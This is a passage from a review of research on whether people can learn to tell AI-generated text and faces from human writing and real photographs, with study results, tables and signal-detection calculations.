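The generator made a larger difference. On stories, players averaged 2.26 points against the smallest GPT-2 and 1.65 against the largest, which has about 13 times as many parameters. The score against the largest model rose to 2.50 with more random word sampling. Players did slightly better against GPT-2 after it had been further trained on recipes, although Dugan and colleagues had expected this training to make its text harder to detect.

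In a second round of data collection, scores for GPT-3 and the largest GPT-2 did not differ significantly, but this is weak evidence that the two were equally convincing. Players in this round averaged only 1.36 on GPT-2's recipes, close to guessing, so the game may have been too hard for their scores to show a difference.

Players had to give a reason each time they answered "machine", and some reasons were much more reliable than others. Answers that cited a lapse in common sense, an irrelevant sentence or a contradiction averaged about 2.5 points, compared with 1.78 for those that cited bad grammar. The more reliable reasons were faults in what the text says, so players who looked for them were also partly judging its quality. Detection and quality judgement overlap in this way only while the generator makes such mistakes.

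### Feedback on every pair

Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, report the clearest evidence so far that readers can learn to recognise machine-written text. Their experiment, which first appeared as *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, used pairs of Czech passages. They gave GPT-4o the first 500 words of a text and asked it to continue in the same style. They then paired about 100 words of its continuation with about 100 words from the rest of the original. Because both passages continued the same text, their topic was little help in telling them apart. The 672 pairs covered a wide range of genres, including fiction, blogs and transcribed speech.

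The 254 participants were mostly young and university-educated, and each judged 17 randomly chosen pairs of texts. For every pair, they said which text was easier to read, which one a human had written, and how confident they were on a seven-point scale. They were randomly assigned either to get feedback after each pair or to see their results only at the end. The feedback showed which text a human had written, but nobody told the participants what to look for.

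Participants were right 65.1% of the time with feedback (95% confidence interval 62.4% to 67.8%) and 55.4% without it (52.0% to 58.7%). Because the test used pairs, a general tendency to suspect machine writing cannot explain the difference.

Accuracy on pairs is not directly comparable with accuracy on single texts, because a pair gives the reader more to go on. The standard conversion for pairs is:

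d' = √2 × z(share of pairs right)

This gives a d' of about 0.19 without feedback and 0.55 with it. Readers with the same sensitivity and no bias towards either answer would judge about 54% and 61% of single texts correctly. The gain of 0.36 is not much larger than the gain of just under 0.3 from Clark and colleagues' examples lesson, though the percentages make the two experiments look very different. A d' of 0.55 is also not high. In a study that Ramos reviewed, 63 university lecturers without any training recognised 57% of AI-written academic excerpts and 64% of human ones, which is a d' of about 0.53, although the texts and readers were different.

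The Czech average does include the first few trials, however, when participants had had little chance to learn. Milička and colleagues estimated the improvement per trial with a logistic regression, a statistical model that works in log-odds. If p is the probability of a right answer, then:

log-odds = ln[p / (1 − p)]

In the feedback group, the log-odds of a correct answer rose by 0.053 with each trial, which multiplied the odds, p / (1 − p), by e^0.053, or about 1.054. Over the 16 steps from the first trial to the 17th, the log-odds rose by 16 × 0.053, or about 0.85, so the final odds were about 2.3 times (e^0.85) the initial odds. We can roughly convert this into accuracy by assuming that the group's accuracy on the middle trial equalled its average of 65.1%.

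| Trial | Log-odds | Odds | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 9 | 0.62 | 1.9 | 65% |
| 17 | 1.05 | 2.8 | 74% |

The starting value is close to the other group's average, as expected if feedback made the difference. The final value is much less certain. The 95% confidence interval for the gain per trial is 0.027 to 0.079. At the low end, accuracy would rise from 60% to 70%, and at the high end, from 50% to 78%. The calculation also assumes steady improvement, but the actual scores fluctuated, and the feedback group was consistently ahead only in the second half. At the same rate, another 17 trials would bring accuracy to about 88%, but nobody has tested this, and gains from practice usually shrink.

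Participants without feedback did not improve. Their log-odds changed by −0.012 per trial, which is not distinguishable from zero. This is what Kahneman and Klein's account of intuition predicts for people who never learn whether they were right. Participants who often used language models did no better, although Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer found in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* that such people can be very good at detecting machine-written text.

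Feedback does not always work. Milička and colleagues note that Jakesch and colleagues also tried it and saw no improvement, and it did not help group A in Dugan and colleagues' game. The Czech readers may have learned more easily because they saw both texts side by side and could check which differences mattered.

### Correcting a mistaken cue

The participants' mistakes help explain how they improved so quickly. They found the AI text easier to read in about 70% of the pairs, but tended to assume the easier text was the human one. Someone who always followed this rule would have been right in only about 30% of the pairs.

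Feedback weakened readers' habit of choosing the easier text as the human one, but did not end it. Without feedback, the odds of a right answer were almost eight times as high when the human text seemed easier to read as when the AI text did. With feedback, they were 3.4 times as high. Someone who always chose the harder text as the human one would have scored about 70%, more than the feedback group's average.

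Feedback may have taught people how to interpret a difference they could already see. They noticed that one text read more smoothly, but had to learn whether this pointed to a human or a machine. Several people in the group without feedback were wrong so consistently that they were probably responding to a real difference and interpreting it backwards. Milička and colleagues saw no such pattern in the feedback group. However, participants had to say which text was easier to read just before they judged who had written it, which may have led them to rely on readability more than they normally would.

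Expectations about style also misled people. Participants without feedback seemed to expect AI to write like a scientific paper or an official document, with many nouns, close links between sentences and few signs of spontaneity. They did better when GPT-4o's text had moved in that direction. In the feedback group, these features made no significant difference.

Beliefs about grammar may also matter. In the group without feedback, people who agreed more strongly that AI writes grammatically correct texts were right more often. This is consistent with the errors made by Clark and colleagues' workers. But Milička and colleagues advise caution, because answers to their nine questions about attitudes to AI showed no consistent pattern.

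### Confidence before and after feedback

Without feedback, people were wrong more often when they were more confident. The log-odds of a right answer fell by 0.137 with each extra point on the confidence scale, and at the highest level people were right less than half the time. Readers who follow a mistaken cue will produce this pattern, because they feel surest when the cue is strongest.

Feedback removed the inversion by changing which answers people felt confident about. Their average confidence was nearly the same with feedback (4.2) as without it (4.3). In Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's quiz experiments, by contrast, people could become better calibrated just by adjusting the numbers they stated.

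Even with feedback, confidence only weakly predicted accuracy. Each extra point of confidence raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.089, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.012 to 0.190, so there may have been no relation at all. Milička and colleagues state that feedback significantly improved calibration, and the two groups' slopes did differ, by about three times the standard error of the difference. But this doesn't establish that people who feel certain after 17 trials are usually right. A seven-point scale also can't strictly measure calibration, because an answer of 6 doesn't stand for any particular probability.

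Milička and colleagues suggest that teachers could use their software for practice, and warn that an overconfident teacher may wrongly accuse a student. Feedback might at least show such teachers that their certainty is misplaced. But the experiment did not test a teacher's usual task, which is to judge a single essay.

### Other generators, languages and delays

Participants in the Czech experiment saw new pairs in every trial, from many genres, so what they learned applied beyond particular texts. However, all the AI passages came from the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Milička and colleagues did not test whether the gain would carry over to another generator or last until the next day.

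They also tested only Czech. They chose it because language models learn from far less Czech than English text, so the models may leave different traces in the two languages. Although the data and software are public, there appears to be no published replication as of December 2026.

Readers trained on one generator could do much worse on a new one, because the useful cues have changed before. Players of Dugan and colleagues' game could catch GPT-2 by its lapses in logic and relevance. The Czech readers had to learn that GPT-4o's text usually read more smoothly than the human text. People who had learned from GPT-2 to treat clumsy writing as a sign of a machine would have started the Czech task with the wrong rule. Those who learned to distrust smooth writing would have the same problem if a model wrote more roughly or a user asked it to.

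## Frequent users of language models tested on unfamiliar models

People who write or edit with a language model every day may learn to recognise its style without taking a course. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found five people who could reliably identify articles by GPT-4o, then tested them on articles by models that most of them had never used. The Czech feedback experiment did not test transfer in this way.

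### How the researchers chose the readers

The study used five sets of 60 nonfiction articles. In each set, 30 came from American publications such as *National Geographic* and the *Wall Street Journal*, and a language model had written the other 30 from the same titles and subtitles. Readers saw the articles in random order, without titles. They said whether a human or an AI had written each one, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and wrote a paragraph of reasons. Nobody told them which answers were right. Two of the sets contained AI articles that the researchers had disguised to avoid detection, but the group's majority vote was right about all of them.

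Russell and colleagues began with five freelancers whose experience with language models varied. Four of them did little better than guessing on the first set, which used GPT-4o. The fifth, who edited AI text every day, was almost always right. The researchers then looked for similar people and recruited ten editors and writers who often used language models and had edited the models' output.

The ten recruits first judged five difficult articles, each of which at most two of the original five readers had got right. The five recruits who got at least four right went on to judge the rest of the set. Four of them got at least 54 of the 60 articles right and joined the first strong reader as the study's "experts".

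Luck can't explain these scores. Someone guessing has about a 19% chance of getting at least four articles out of five right, but less than one chance in a billion of getting 54 out of 60. Very accurate readers exist, and they don't seem to be rare among people who edit AI text. But six of the ten recruits did not qualify, so the study does not show that frequent users are accurate as a group, although its title suggests they are. Five of the six who didn't qualify never took the full test, so their ability on ordinary articles is unknown.

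On the first set, the experts caught 93% of the AI articles and wrongly called 3% to 4% of the human ones AI. The four non-experts caught 57% and wrongly called about 52% of the human ones AI. Sensitivity (d') was about 3.3 for the experts and 0.1 for the non-experts, compared with about 0.55 for the Czech readers who received feedback. The gap between experts and non-experts partly reflects how the experts were chosen, because they had to score high on this set to qualify. Their results on the later sets are a fairer measure of their skill.

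The non-experts were also nearly as confident as the experts, averaging 4.03 out of 5 against 4.39.

### What kind of use might teach people

Frequent use alone does not seem to be enough to recognize AI text. One of the non-experts, who worked in finance and operations, used ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama every day but not for writing. Two other non-experts wrote for a living but had rarely or never used a language model. Frequent use did not help the readers in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* either. Researchers at Temple University found that people who spent more time on smartphones and social media were more likely to mistake AI text for human text.

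Editing AI text could teach people more than these kinds of exposure do. Someone who asks a model for a draft knows that a model wrote it, so every draft is a labelled example, and editing it means reading closely and deciding what to change. People scrolling through posts seldom find out which ones an AI wrote. Only the editors meet both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for learning.

Another possibility is that people with a sharp ear for style are more likely to become editors, and would have done well anyway. But professional skill with language is not enough. Farrell (2026), in *Can professional translators identify machine-generated text?*, gave 69 translators three short stories in Italian, two by GPT-4o and one by the novelist Alberto Moravia. Of the 68 who rated all three, 11 clearly separated the AI stories from the human one, but nine clearly got them the wrong way round. Years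 of experience made no significant difference. Ramos lists studies in which professional coaches often could not recognise AI-generated training plans, and spine surgeons could not recognise AI-generated application statements.

Learning a list of typical faults may not replace experience either. Farrell had earlier trained 23 translation students to look for such faults in AI text, and only two then identified the texts correctly. The students found most of the faults in the human text as well. To establish that editing teaches detection, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to edit with a language model for several weeks and compare them with people who did not.

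### Results on new generators

All five experts had used ChatGPT, so they probably knew the style of GPT-4o or a closely related model. Only Annotator 5 had used Claude, Anthropic's model family. None had used a reasoning model as advanced as OpenAI's o1-pro, which works through a problem at length before it answers. The table gives each expert's hit rate, with the false alarm rate in brackets. Each set had 30 AI and 30 human articles, so one article changes a rate by about three percentage points.

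| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 97% (3%) | 100% (0%) | 97% (7%) |
| Annotator 2 | 97% (0%) | 80% (30%) | 90% (10%) |
| Annotator 3 | 87% (7%) | 100% (0%) | 17% (0%) |
| Annotator 4 | 90% (7%) | 97% (13%) | 100% (0%) |
| Annotator 5 | 93% (0%) | 93% (7%) | 93% (0%) |
| Average | 93% (3%) | 94% (10%) | 79% (3%) |
| Majority vote | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) | 97% (0%) |

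Most of the skill carried over to Claude. Annotators 1, 3 and 4 had never used Claude, yet they caught at least 97% of the articles it wrote, slightly more than Annotator 5, who had used it. They must have learned something from other models that was also true of Claude.

Annotator 2 did much worse. With the small-sample correction for rates of 0% and 100%, d' fell from about 3.8 on GPT-4o to 1.3 on Claude. The drop in hits from 29 articles to 24 could be chance, but the rise in false alarms from none to nine is much harder to explain that way. The false alarms are also odd because changing the generator does not change how people write. The set contained new human articles, but the other four experts found them hardly any harder than the first ones. Perhaps Annotator 2 did not find the familiar signs of AI writing and relied on weaker ones that human articles also contained.

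Annotator 3 caught all 30 of Claude's articles, but then only 5 of the 30 by o1-pro. Annotator 3 still labelled every human article correctly, so overall accuracy was 58%. Here the main change was in the criterion, which rose from about 0.2 to 1.5, a very strong bias towards answering "human". Sensitivity seems to have fallen too, from about 2.5 to 1.2, but this estimate is rough because there were only five hits and no false alarms.

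The experts' confidence fell little, as one would expect without feedback. It averaged 4.38 on Claude and 4.21 on o1-pro, although their average hit rate was 15 points lower on o1-pro.

### Which cues failed and which carried over

The readers' written explanations help account for these differences, though the reasons people give may not be the ones that guided them. Readers mentioned vocabulary in 53% of the explanations, sentence structure in 36% and originality in 24%.

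Annotator 2 relied more than the others on words that AI overuses, such as "crucial" and "testament". This works well when the reader knows which words the model overuses. Annotator 2 knew this for ChatGPT but not for Claude, and did better on all the sets that used OpenAI's models. Relying on such words can also lead readers to mistake human writing for AI, because people use them too. Across the five sets, 31% of the experts' explanations for these mistakes mentioned vocabulary.

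Annotator 3 took informal writing, including contractions, slang and words like "just" and "actually", as a sign of a human author. o1-pro often wrote this way. Annotator 3 mentioned formality in two-thirds of their explanations for o1-pro's articles, compared with none in the two preceding sets. The belief had done no visible harm while the models wrote formally, but with o1-pro it became a reason to judge AI text as human-written.

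Models from different companies shared some artefacts. The name Emily or Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's, often as the name of an invented expert. Only Annotator 1 noticed this. The shared cue fits Thorndike and Woodworth's idea that practice carries over through identical elements, but such an element can disappear quickly, as it did with o1-pro, which preferred the names of real people. Annotator 1 still caught 97% of o1-pro's articles and so must have had other cues.

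Readers who looked at broader qualities had the most stable results. Annotator 5 asked whether quotations sounded like real speech, and caught 28 of the 30 AI articles in every set. Annotator 4 looked at how an article flowed, how specific its details were and why anyone would have written it. These cues may last longer because a model can stop overusing a word more easily than it can invent convincing quotations. But the pattern comes from only five people, and better models may not have these faults either.

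With o1-pro, the experts also wrote more about signs of a human author. They noted, for example, that journalists repeat the word "says", while AI tends to vary it with "notes" or "explains".

The non-experts made mistakes similar to those of the workers in Clark and colleagues' study. They treated any unusual or elaborate word, or a neutral tone, as a sign of AI, so they wrongly labeled many human articles as AI-written. They also believed that humans write more grammatically than AI, whereas the experts knew that human articles contain more small errors.

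### Why the majority vote looks better than its members

Russell and colleagues found that the majority vote of five experts was wrong on only one of 300 articles. Of the automatic detectors they tested, only the commercial program Pangram did about as well. The group did remarkably well, but its result is little evidence of how far any one member can be trusted with a new generator.

Annotator 3 labeled 25 of the 30 o1-pro articles as human-written, but the majority vote was wrong on only one because the other four annotators seldom made mistakes. That article was about the search for a hidden planet, and the three annotators who relied most on vocabulary and sentence structure found too few clues in it. A majority vote protects against a mistaken cue only if most voters don't rely on it, so if two more annotators had shared Annotator 3's belief about informal writing, the group could have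 missed most of o1-pro's articles.

Teachers and editors usually judge alone, so individual scores matter. Two of the five experts did much worse on one of the two new generators, which could not have been predicted from their earlier scores. Annotator 2 had the highest score on GPT-4o, and Annotator 3 had a perfect score on Claude. An employer who hired either of them based on those scores would have greatly overestimated their ability on the next model.

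Because the experts noticed different cues, Russell and colleagues suggest that training could teach each expert the cues the others noticed, but they did not try this.

### New kinds of text

The study provides much less evidence about other kinds of writing. In the pilot, the original five readers also judged stories from a Reddit forum and AI stories written from the same prompts. Only one reader, Annotator 1, was an expert and caught 97% of the AI stories. The non-experts caught 63% on average.

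The published table lists false alarm rates of 93% for Annotator 1 and 77% to 80% for the others, but these figures may be the share of human stories that readers identified correctly. Annotator 1's false alarm rate would then be 7%. If the figures are false alarm rates, Annotator 1 called nearly every story AI and could hardly tell AI stories from human ones, and the non-experts did worse than guessing. But according to the accompanying text, the non-experts did better on stories than on articles. Even if the column is mislabeled, this is a weak test of transfer, because many of the human stories were easy to recognize by their text-message spellings, capital letters and crude language.

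In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025) asked 19 researchers and practitioners who worked with language models to tell AI text from human text, each in a native language. Their average accuracy was 87.6% across nine languages and 16 collections of texts. Most of the tests used pairs of one human and one AI text, which are easier to judge than single texts, and in some tests the readers saw labelled examples first.

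Accuracy varied widely around the average. It was 100% on some collections of news, but 51% on Vietnamese Wikipedia articles and 50% on Arabic tweets, no better than guessing. Wang and colleagues attribute the difficulty of Wikipedia to its wide use in training models, which learn to imitate it well. The tweets were short, came in four dialects and appeared one at a time. Experience with language models evidently helps little when the text offers few cues.

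Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the text, and larger models were not always harder to recognise. One reader of Italian news was right about every pair that included text by GPT-4o and 88% of those with text by Anita, a much smaller model adapted to Italian. Arabic tweets by GPT-4o, however, were harder to recognise than those by the smaller Qwen2.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) also compared expert and lay readers in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, but asked them to judge quality by choosing which literary passage they preferred.

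### Ordinary readers in 2026

Studies that recruit the general public still find little skill. *TURING* (Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues, 2026) collected 7,943 usable judgements from 214 people on 500 texts in ten genres, half human and half AI. People were right about 59% of the time, a d' of roughly 0.46. They were slightly biased towards answering "human", did better on factual and highly structured texts, and found some generators' texts easier to identify than others. Practice improved accuracy by a negligible 0.1% to 0.2%. In Lancaster University's *Text editions* (2026), an online quiz with hotel reviews, people averaged 9.71 out of 15, or about 65%.

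Participants in *Can Humans Tell?* showed no detectable ability to tell human news from AI news, but about 98% of the texts were machine-made. If the judgements were split in the same proportion, fewer than 50 of the 2,318 were of human texts. That is enough to rule out a difference as large as the experts', but a d' of 0.3, like that produced by Clark and colleagues' lesson with examples, could easily go undetected.

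The same imbalance makes two of the study's other findings hard to interpret. Participants who said they were familiar with fake news judged the source of texts more accurately (a correlation of 0.35), and accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 judgements, then declined after about 30. Greater suspicion alone could explain both the correlation and the early improvement.

These results are consistent with those of Russell and colleagues, whose non-experts also scored close to chance. A few very good readers may barely affect an average over a thousand people, and in Farrell's experiment the translators who were clearly right and those who were clearly wrong largely cancelled each other out.

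### Models released in 2026

Russell and colleagues tested expert readers on text from 2024 models, and as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published a retest with 2026 models. Some of the same researchers have since tested AI models as detectors. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier models need only one text* that Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human texts in English. Accuracy was only slightly lower on stories newer than the detectors' training data, and the reasons the models gave largely matched traits that earlier research had found in AI writing. Recent AI text therefore still has consistent patterns, but nobody has shown that people can spot them.

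The companies' styles also remain distinct. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A reader who has learned one company's favourite words could therefore still have trouble with another's, as Annotator 2 did. Texts by other companies' models were harder to attribute. Desai and colleagues report that the detectors usually mistook Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, for Claude. Someone who knows Claude's style well might recognise Kimi K3's text without ever having used it.

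## Teaching people to find faults in AI-generated faces

The usual lesson on AI-generated faces shows and explains examples of visible faults, such as a tooth in the middle of the upper jaw, mismatched earrings, or hair that merges with the skin. Some lessons add practice with feedback. Trained people nearly always catch more AI faces than untrained people. But they often also mistake more real faces for AI, and how much they improve overall depends heavily on which generator made the faces.

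### Early experiments

Nightingale and Farid (2022), in *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, asked 315 people to judge whether faces were real or AI-generated. Each person saw 128 faces from a pool of 400 real ones and 400 generated by StyleGAN2, and their answers were right 48.2% of the time. Another 219 people, who saw a short tutorial on typical faults and were told after each answer whether it was right, scored 59.0%.

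Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg (2022) point out several problems with this comparison in *Testing Human Ability To Detect "Deepfake" Images of Human Faces*. Nightingale and Farid did not assign people to the two groups at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. The trained group got both a tutorial and feedback, so either could have produced the gain. Nightingale and Farid had also removed AI faces with obvious faults from the test, which left fewer of the faults the tutorial taught people to find. Chen, Seo and colleagues (2025) note in *A Study of Training Strategies on Enhancing Human Detection of AI-Synthesized Faces* that the trained group did not improve during the test, so feedback probably contributed little.

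Bray and colleagues randomly assigned 280 people to four groups. One group looked at 20 faces labelled as AI-generated. Another read a list of ten signs, including mismatched glasses, strange clothing fabric and warped faces in the background. A third group read the same list and saw reminders under every test image. The control group ranked greeting messages instead. Everyone then judged 20 faces, one at a time, from a pool of 50 real faces and 50 unselected StyleGAN2 faces. In the table, d' and c are calculated from each group's average rates.

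| Group | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 52% | 32% | 59.7% | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Labelled AI faces | 62% | 40% | 60.5% | 0.55 | −0.03 |
| List of signs | 62% | 34% | 64.2% | 0.72 | 0.05 |
| List with reminders | 69% | 40% | 64.3% | 0.76 | −0.12 |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant (F(3, 276) = 1.95, p > 0.1). The control group's overall accuracy was 59.65%, less than five points below the best group. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, later gave the control group's accuracy as 51%, which would mean that the lessons added about ten points, but that figure is close to the group's hit rate on AI faces.

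The lessons did make people more likely to call a face AI. The control group called 8.4 of the 20 faces AI on average, although about ten were. The other groups averaged between 9.7 and 10.9, so the lessons mostly corrected a bias towards answering "real". Looking at labelled AI faces seems to have had no other effect.

The lists of signs may have helped a little more. Combined, the two groups that read them were 4.5 points more accurate than the control group, a gap slightly more than twice its standard error. Bray and colleagues did not plan this comparison, so it is only weak evidence. However, they chose their sample size to detect a moderate effect and could easily have missed a small one.

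Some signs were also much more useful than others. When participants called a face AI, they most often cited accessories that made no sense, but those judgments were wrong almost as often as they were right. They cited strange fabric and mismatched earrings less often, and were usually right when they did. A shorter list might have worked better. Participants were confident throughout, averaging 6.8 on a nine-point scale, but their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy.

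Although both studies used StyleGAN2, untrained people scored over 11 points higher in Bray and colleagues' study than in Nightingale and Farid's, probably because Bray and colleagues kept the flawed faces. That gap is larger than the effect of any of their lessons.

### Super-recognisers and typical participants

Gray and colleagues tested a lesson with super-recognisers, who are exceptionally good at recognising faces, and with typical participants recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. The super-recognisers had scored at least two standard deviations above average on at least three face tests. In the lesson, which took about five minutes, participants saw six AI faces with a description of the fault in each, judged ten practice faces with feedback, and then looked at the faulty faces again.

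The test used 80 real faces and 80 generated by StyleGAN3, shown one at a time. Each person took it either with or without the lesson, so practice on an earlier test cannot explain the results. But Gray and colleagues recruited the two groups separately rather than assigning people at random. The trained super-recognisers scored slightly lower on some of the face tests than the untrained ones, so greater talent does not explain why they did better.

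| | Super-recognisers, untrained | Super-recognisers, trained | Typical, untrained | Typical, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 63 | 76 | 61 | 70 |
| Hit rate | 41% | 64% | 31% | 51% |
| False alarm rate | 39% | about 36% | 46% | about 51% |
| Sensitivity (d') | 0.02 | 0.74 | −0.49 | −0.07 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.32 | −0.02 | 0.34 | 0.00 |

The false alarm rates for untrained people come from Live Science's *AI is getting better and better at generating faces*, and those for trained people are estimates from the average d' and c.

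The super-recognisers clearly learned to discriminate. They caught 23 points more of the AI faces without calling more real faces AI.

Without training, the typical participants did worse than chance, because they labeled real faces as AI more often than they did AI faces. This is an example of AI hyperrealism, in which AI faces seem more human than real ones. The lesson raised their hit rate by 20 points, but they then labeled about half of each kind as AI, so they still could not tell the faces apart. On a test with equal numbers of both, removing their systematic mistake would have raised their accuracy from about 42% to 50%.

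The gain in d' did not differ significantly between super-recognisers and typical participants. Gray and colleagues conclude that super-recognisers' advantage does not come from noticing these faults, because if it did, they should have learned less from the lesson. This is plausible, but someone who already notices some faults can still learn to notice others.

Trained participants also took longer over each face. Typical participants' response time rose from 1.6 to 3.0 seconds, and super-recognisers' from 2.2 to 4.3. Looking longer is probably not enough, because another group of untrained people with average face recognition took 2.3 seconds and did no better than those who took 1.6. Among the trained typical participants, though, slower people were more accurate (a correlation of 0.32), so extra time may help mainly when people know what to look for.

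### Two faces at once

In another experiment, Gray and colleagues showed new participants one real face and one AI face side by side and asked which was not real. As with the pairs of Czech texts, participants can't score higher on this task just by being more suspicious, because exactly one of the two faces is AI.

Super-recognisers were right about 54% of the pairs without the lesson and 64% with it. Typical participants improved from 42% to 48%, which was again no better than chance. The lesson helped, but less than the single-face test suggested. Sensitivity rose by 0.39 for super-recognisers, compared with 0.71 on single faces, and by 0.22 for typical participants, compared with 0.42.

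The lesson showed practice faces one at a time, which may have prepared people better for the single-face test than for the test with pairs. Part of the larger gain on single faces may also not be real, because d' is less reliable when c shifts, and c shifted by more than 0.3 on that test. The results for pairs are therefore safer to rely on.

The benefit also varied between faces. In the paired test, training raised super-recognisers' accuracy by more than ten points on 40 of the 80 AI faces and lowered it on 20. For typical participants, the numbers were 30 and 28.

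### Tests with more than one generator

Rehman, Meier and colleagues (2025) ran the 184-person experiment in *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*. Halfway through a test of 32 faces, 95 people took a lesson and 89 had a five-minute break. The lesson taught people to examine the ears, eyes, lower face, forehead and hair in turn, and showed examples of common faults. Half of the test faces were real, a quarter came from a GAN based on StyleGAN2, and a quarter came from a diffusion model.

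In the second half of the test, trained people were right 71.1% of the time and the control group 68.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Trained people caught more of the AI faces than the control group did (79% versus 58%) but recognised fewer of the real ones (63% versus 78%).

These averages conceal very different results for the two generators. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published rates.

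| Second half of the test | Trained | Control |
|---|---|---|
| GAN faces called AI | 63% | 24% |
| Diffusion faces called AI | 95% | 93% |
| Real faces called AI | 37% | 22% |
| Accuracy if all AI faces were from the GAN | 63% | 51% |
| Accuracy if all AI faces were from the diffusion model | 79% | 86% |

Greater suspicion explains only part of the improvement on GAN faces. If trained people had only become suspicious enough to raise false alarms from 22% to 37%, their hits on GAN faces would have risen from 24% to about 40%. They reached 63%, so they must also have learned to recognise some of these faces. Nearly everyone already caught the diffusion faces, so for those the lesson mainly made people reject more real photographs. Rehman and colleagues rightly caution against firm conclusions about the two generators, because the second half contained only four faces from each.

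*AI Synthesised Faces* (McGuire, Nightingale and Taylor, 2025) also used GAN and diffusion faces. In its preliminary results, trained people were right 62.0% of the time and untrained people 55.0%, a statistically significant difference. But sensitivity (d') did not differ significantly, at 0.34 with training and 0.26 without. Response bias (c) was −0.56 with training and 0.01 without, meaning that the trained group was much more inclined to answer "AI".

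Greater suspicion can only raise accuracy this much if most of the faces are AI. McGuire and colleagues do not state the proportion, but their figures allow a rough estimate. The trained group's d' and c imply a hit rate of about 77% and a false alarm rate of about 65%. Those rates give 62% accuracy only if about two-thirds of the faces were AI, as they would be if the test used equal numbers of real, GAN and diffusion faces. With equal numbers of real and AI faces, the trained group would have scored about 56% and the untrained group about 55%, so almost all of the seven-point gain would have disappeared.

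Showing people real faces during the lesson may limit this side effect. Chen and colleagues gave 237 people one of three kinds of training. The first was a tutorial on faults in accessories, skin and backgrounds. The second was an exercise in which people looked at three real faces and then an AI face of the same gender and race, to illustrate how a generator learns from photographs. The third combined the two. Everyone judged 32 faces before training, 32 after the first session and 32 after the second.

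All three groups became better at detecting AI faces and more confident. There was no untrained group, so practice may account for some of the improvement. A second session of the tutorial tended to make people worse at recognising real faces, except in the groups whose training included labelled real faces. People who study only faulty AI faces don't learn how often a genuine photograph has a blurred background or an odd earring. This agrees with the research on interleaving, and could also explain why 20 labelled AI faces, shown without real ones, changed only which answer Bray and colleagues' participants favoured.

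### Faults that newer generators do not make

Most of these lessons describe the faults of GANs. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 100 faces from each of five generators to find out which faults other generators share. They used three GANs (StyleGAN2, StyleGAN3 and the 2023 model GRAM-HD), the 2024 diffusion model Stable Diffusion 3.5, and the image generator that ChatGPT offered with GPT-5 in 2025. The table gives the share of faces with each fault. The shares for earrings and glasses count only the faces that wore them.

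| Fault | StyleGAN2 | StyleGAN3 | GRAM-HD | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number or shape of teeth | 1–20% | 20–50% | 20–50% | none | none |
| Mismatched earrings | over 50% | over 50% | over 50% | 20–50% | none |
| Glasses that differ from left to right | over 50% | over 50% | over 50% | none | none |
| Hair merging with skin | 20–50% | over 50% | 20–50% | 20–50% | 1–20% |
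| Too perfect, idealised look | none | none | none | over 50% | over 50% |

A different person labelled each generator's faces, although one researcher checked them all. Small differences between columns may therefore not mean much, but the larger ones are hard to dismiss. Someone who had learned to check teeth, earrings and glasses would have found nothing wrong with GPT-5's faces.

Newer AI faces can still be easier to recognise. Before any training, Guo and colleagues' 524 participants judged single faces correctly about 57% of the time when the AI faces came from StyleGAN2, 78% with GPT-5 and 89% with Stable Diffusion 3.5. Many people apparently notice the idealised look of the newer faces without instruction, whereas a flaw such as a mismatched earring is easy to miss.

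Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, found similarly high scores among 1,664 people who had practised on only four faces, with feedback. They averaged 85.2% on a mix of real photographs and portraits that ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3 had generated in July 2025. The published averages imply a hit rate of about 85%, a false alarm rate of about 14% and a d' of about 2.1, far above the trained super-recognisers' 0.74 on StyleGAN3. Participants scored more than eight points higher on Imagen 3's portraits than on ChatGPT-4o's. Among people using phones, those who said they had looked at texture scored four points higher than others, after allowing for age, sex and the other cues they used.

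Kim and Kim warn that their result reflects only one point in time. Participants found the test through social media and took it for fun, so they may have been more interested in AI images than most people. Accuracy fell with age, by about six points per decade on phones.

People did much worse in other experiments with recent generators. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (2025), they recognised only 20% of the faces made with ChatGPT as synthetic. In *What you see is not what you get anymore*, Högemann, Betke and Thomas (2025) tested images without people. Participants caught 64% of the generated images across all five models, but only 29% of those made by FLUX.1-dev.

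How the researchers obtained the images probably matters as much as the generator's age. Kim and Kim had each generator describe a real portrait and then make a new one from that description. Chen and colleagues generated 5,000 faces with StyleGAN3, and at least two of the three researchers judged only 510 to be high quality. Someone who needs a convincing profile picture can be just as selective, so tests with unselected images may overstate how well people would do against a careful fraudster.

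### General and specific lessons

Guo and colleagues also tested whether people need a separate lesson for each generator. They randomly assigned participants to a general or a specific lesson. The general lesson had a five-minute video about faults in faces from all five generators and ten practice questions. The specific lesson was shorter and covered the generator whose faces the participants would be tested on. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

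| Generator | General lesson, one face | Specific lesson, one face | General lesson, pairs | Specific lesson, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | +11.1 | +10.4 | +12.1 | +12.6 |
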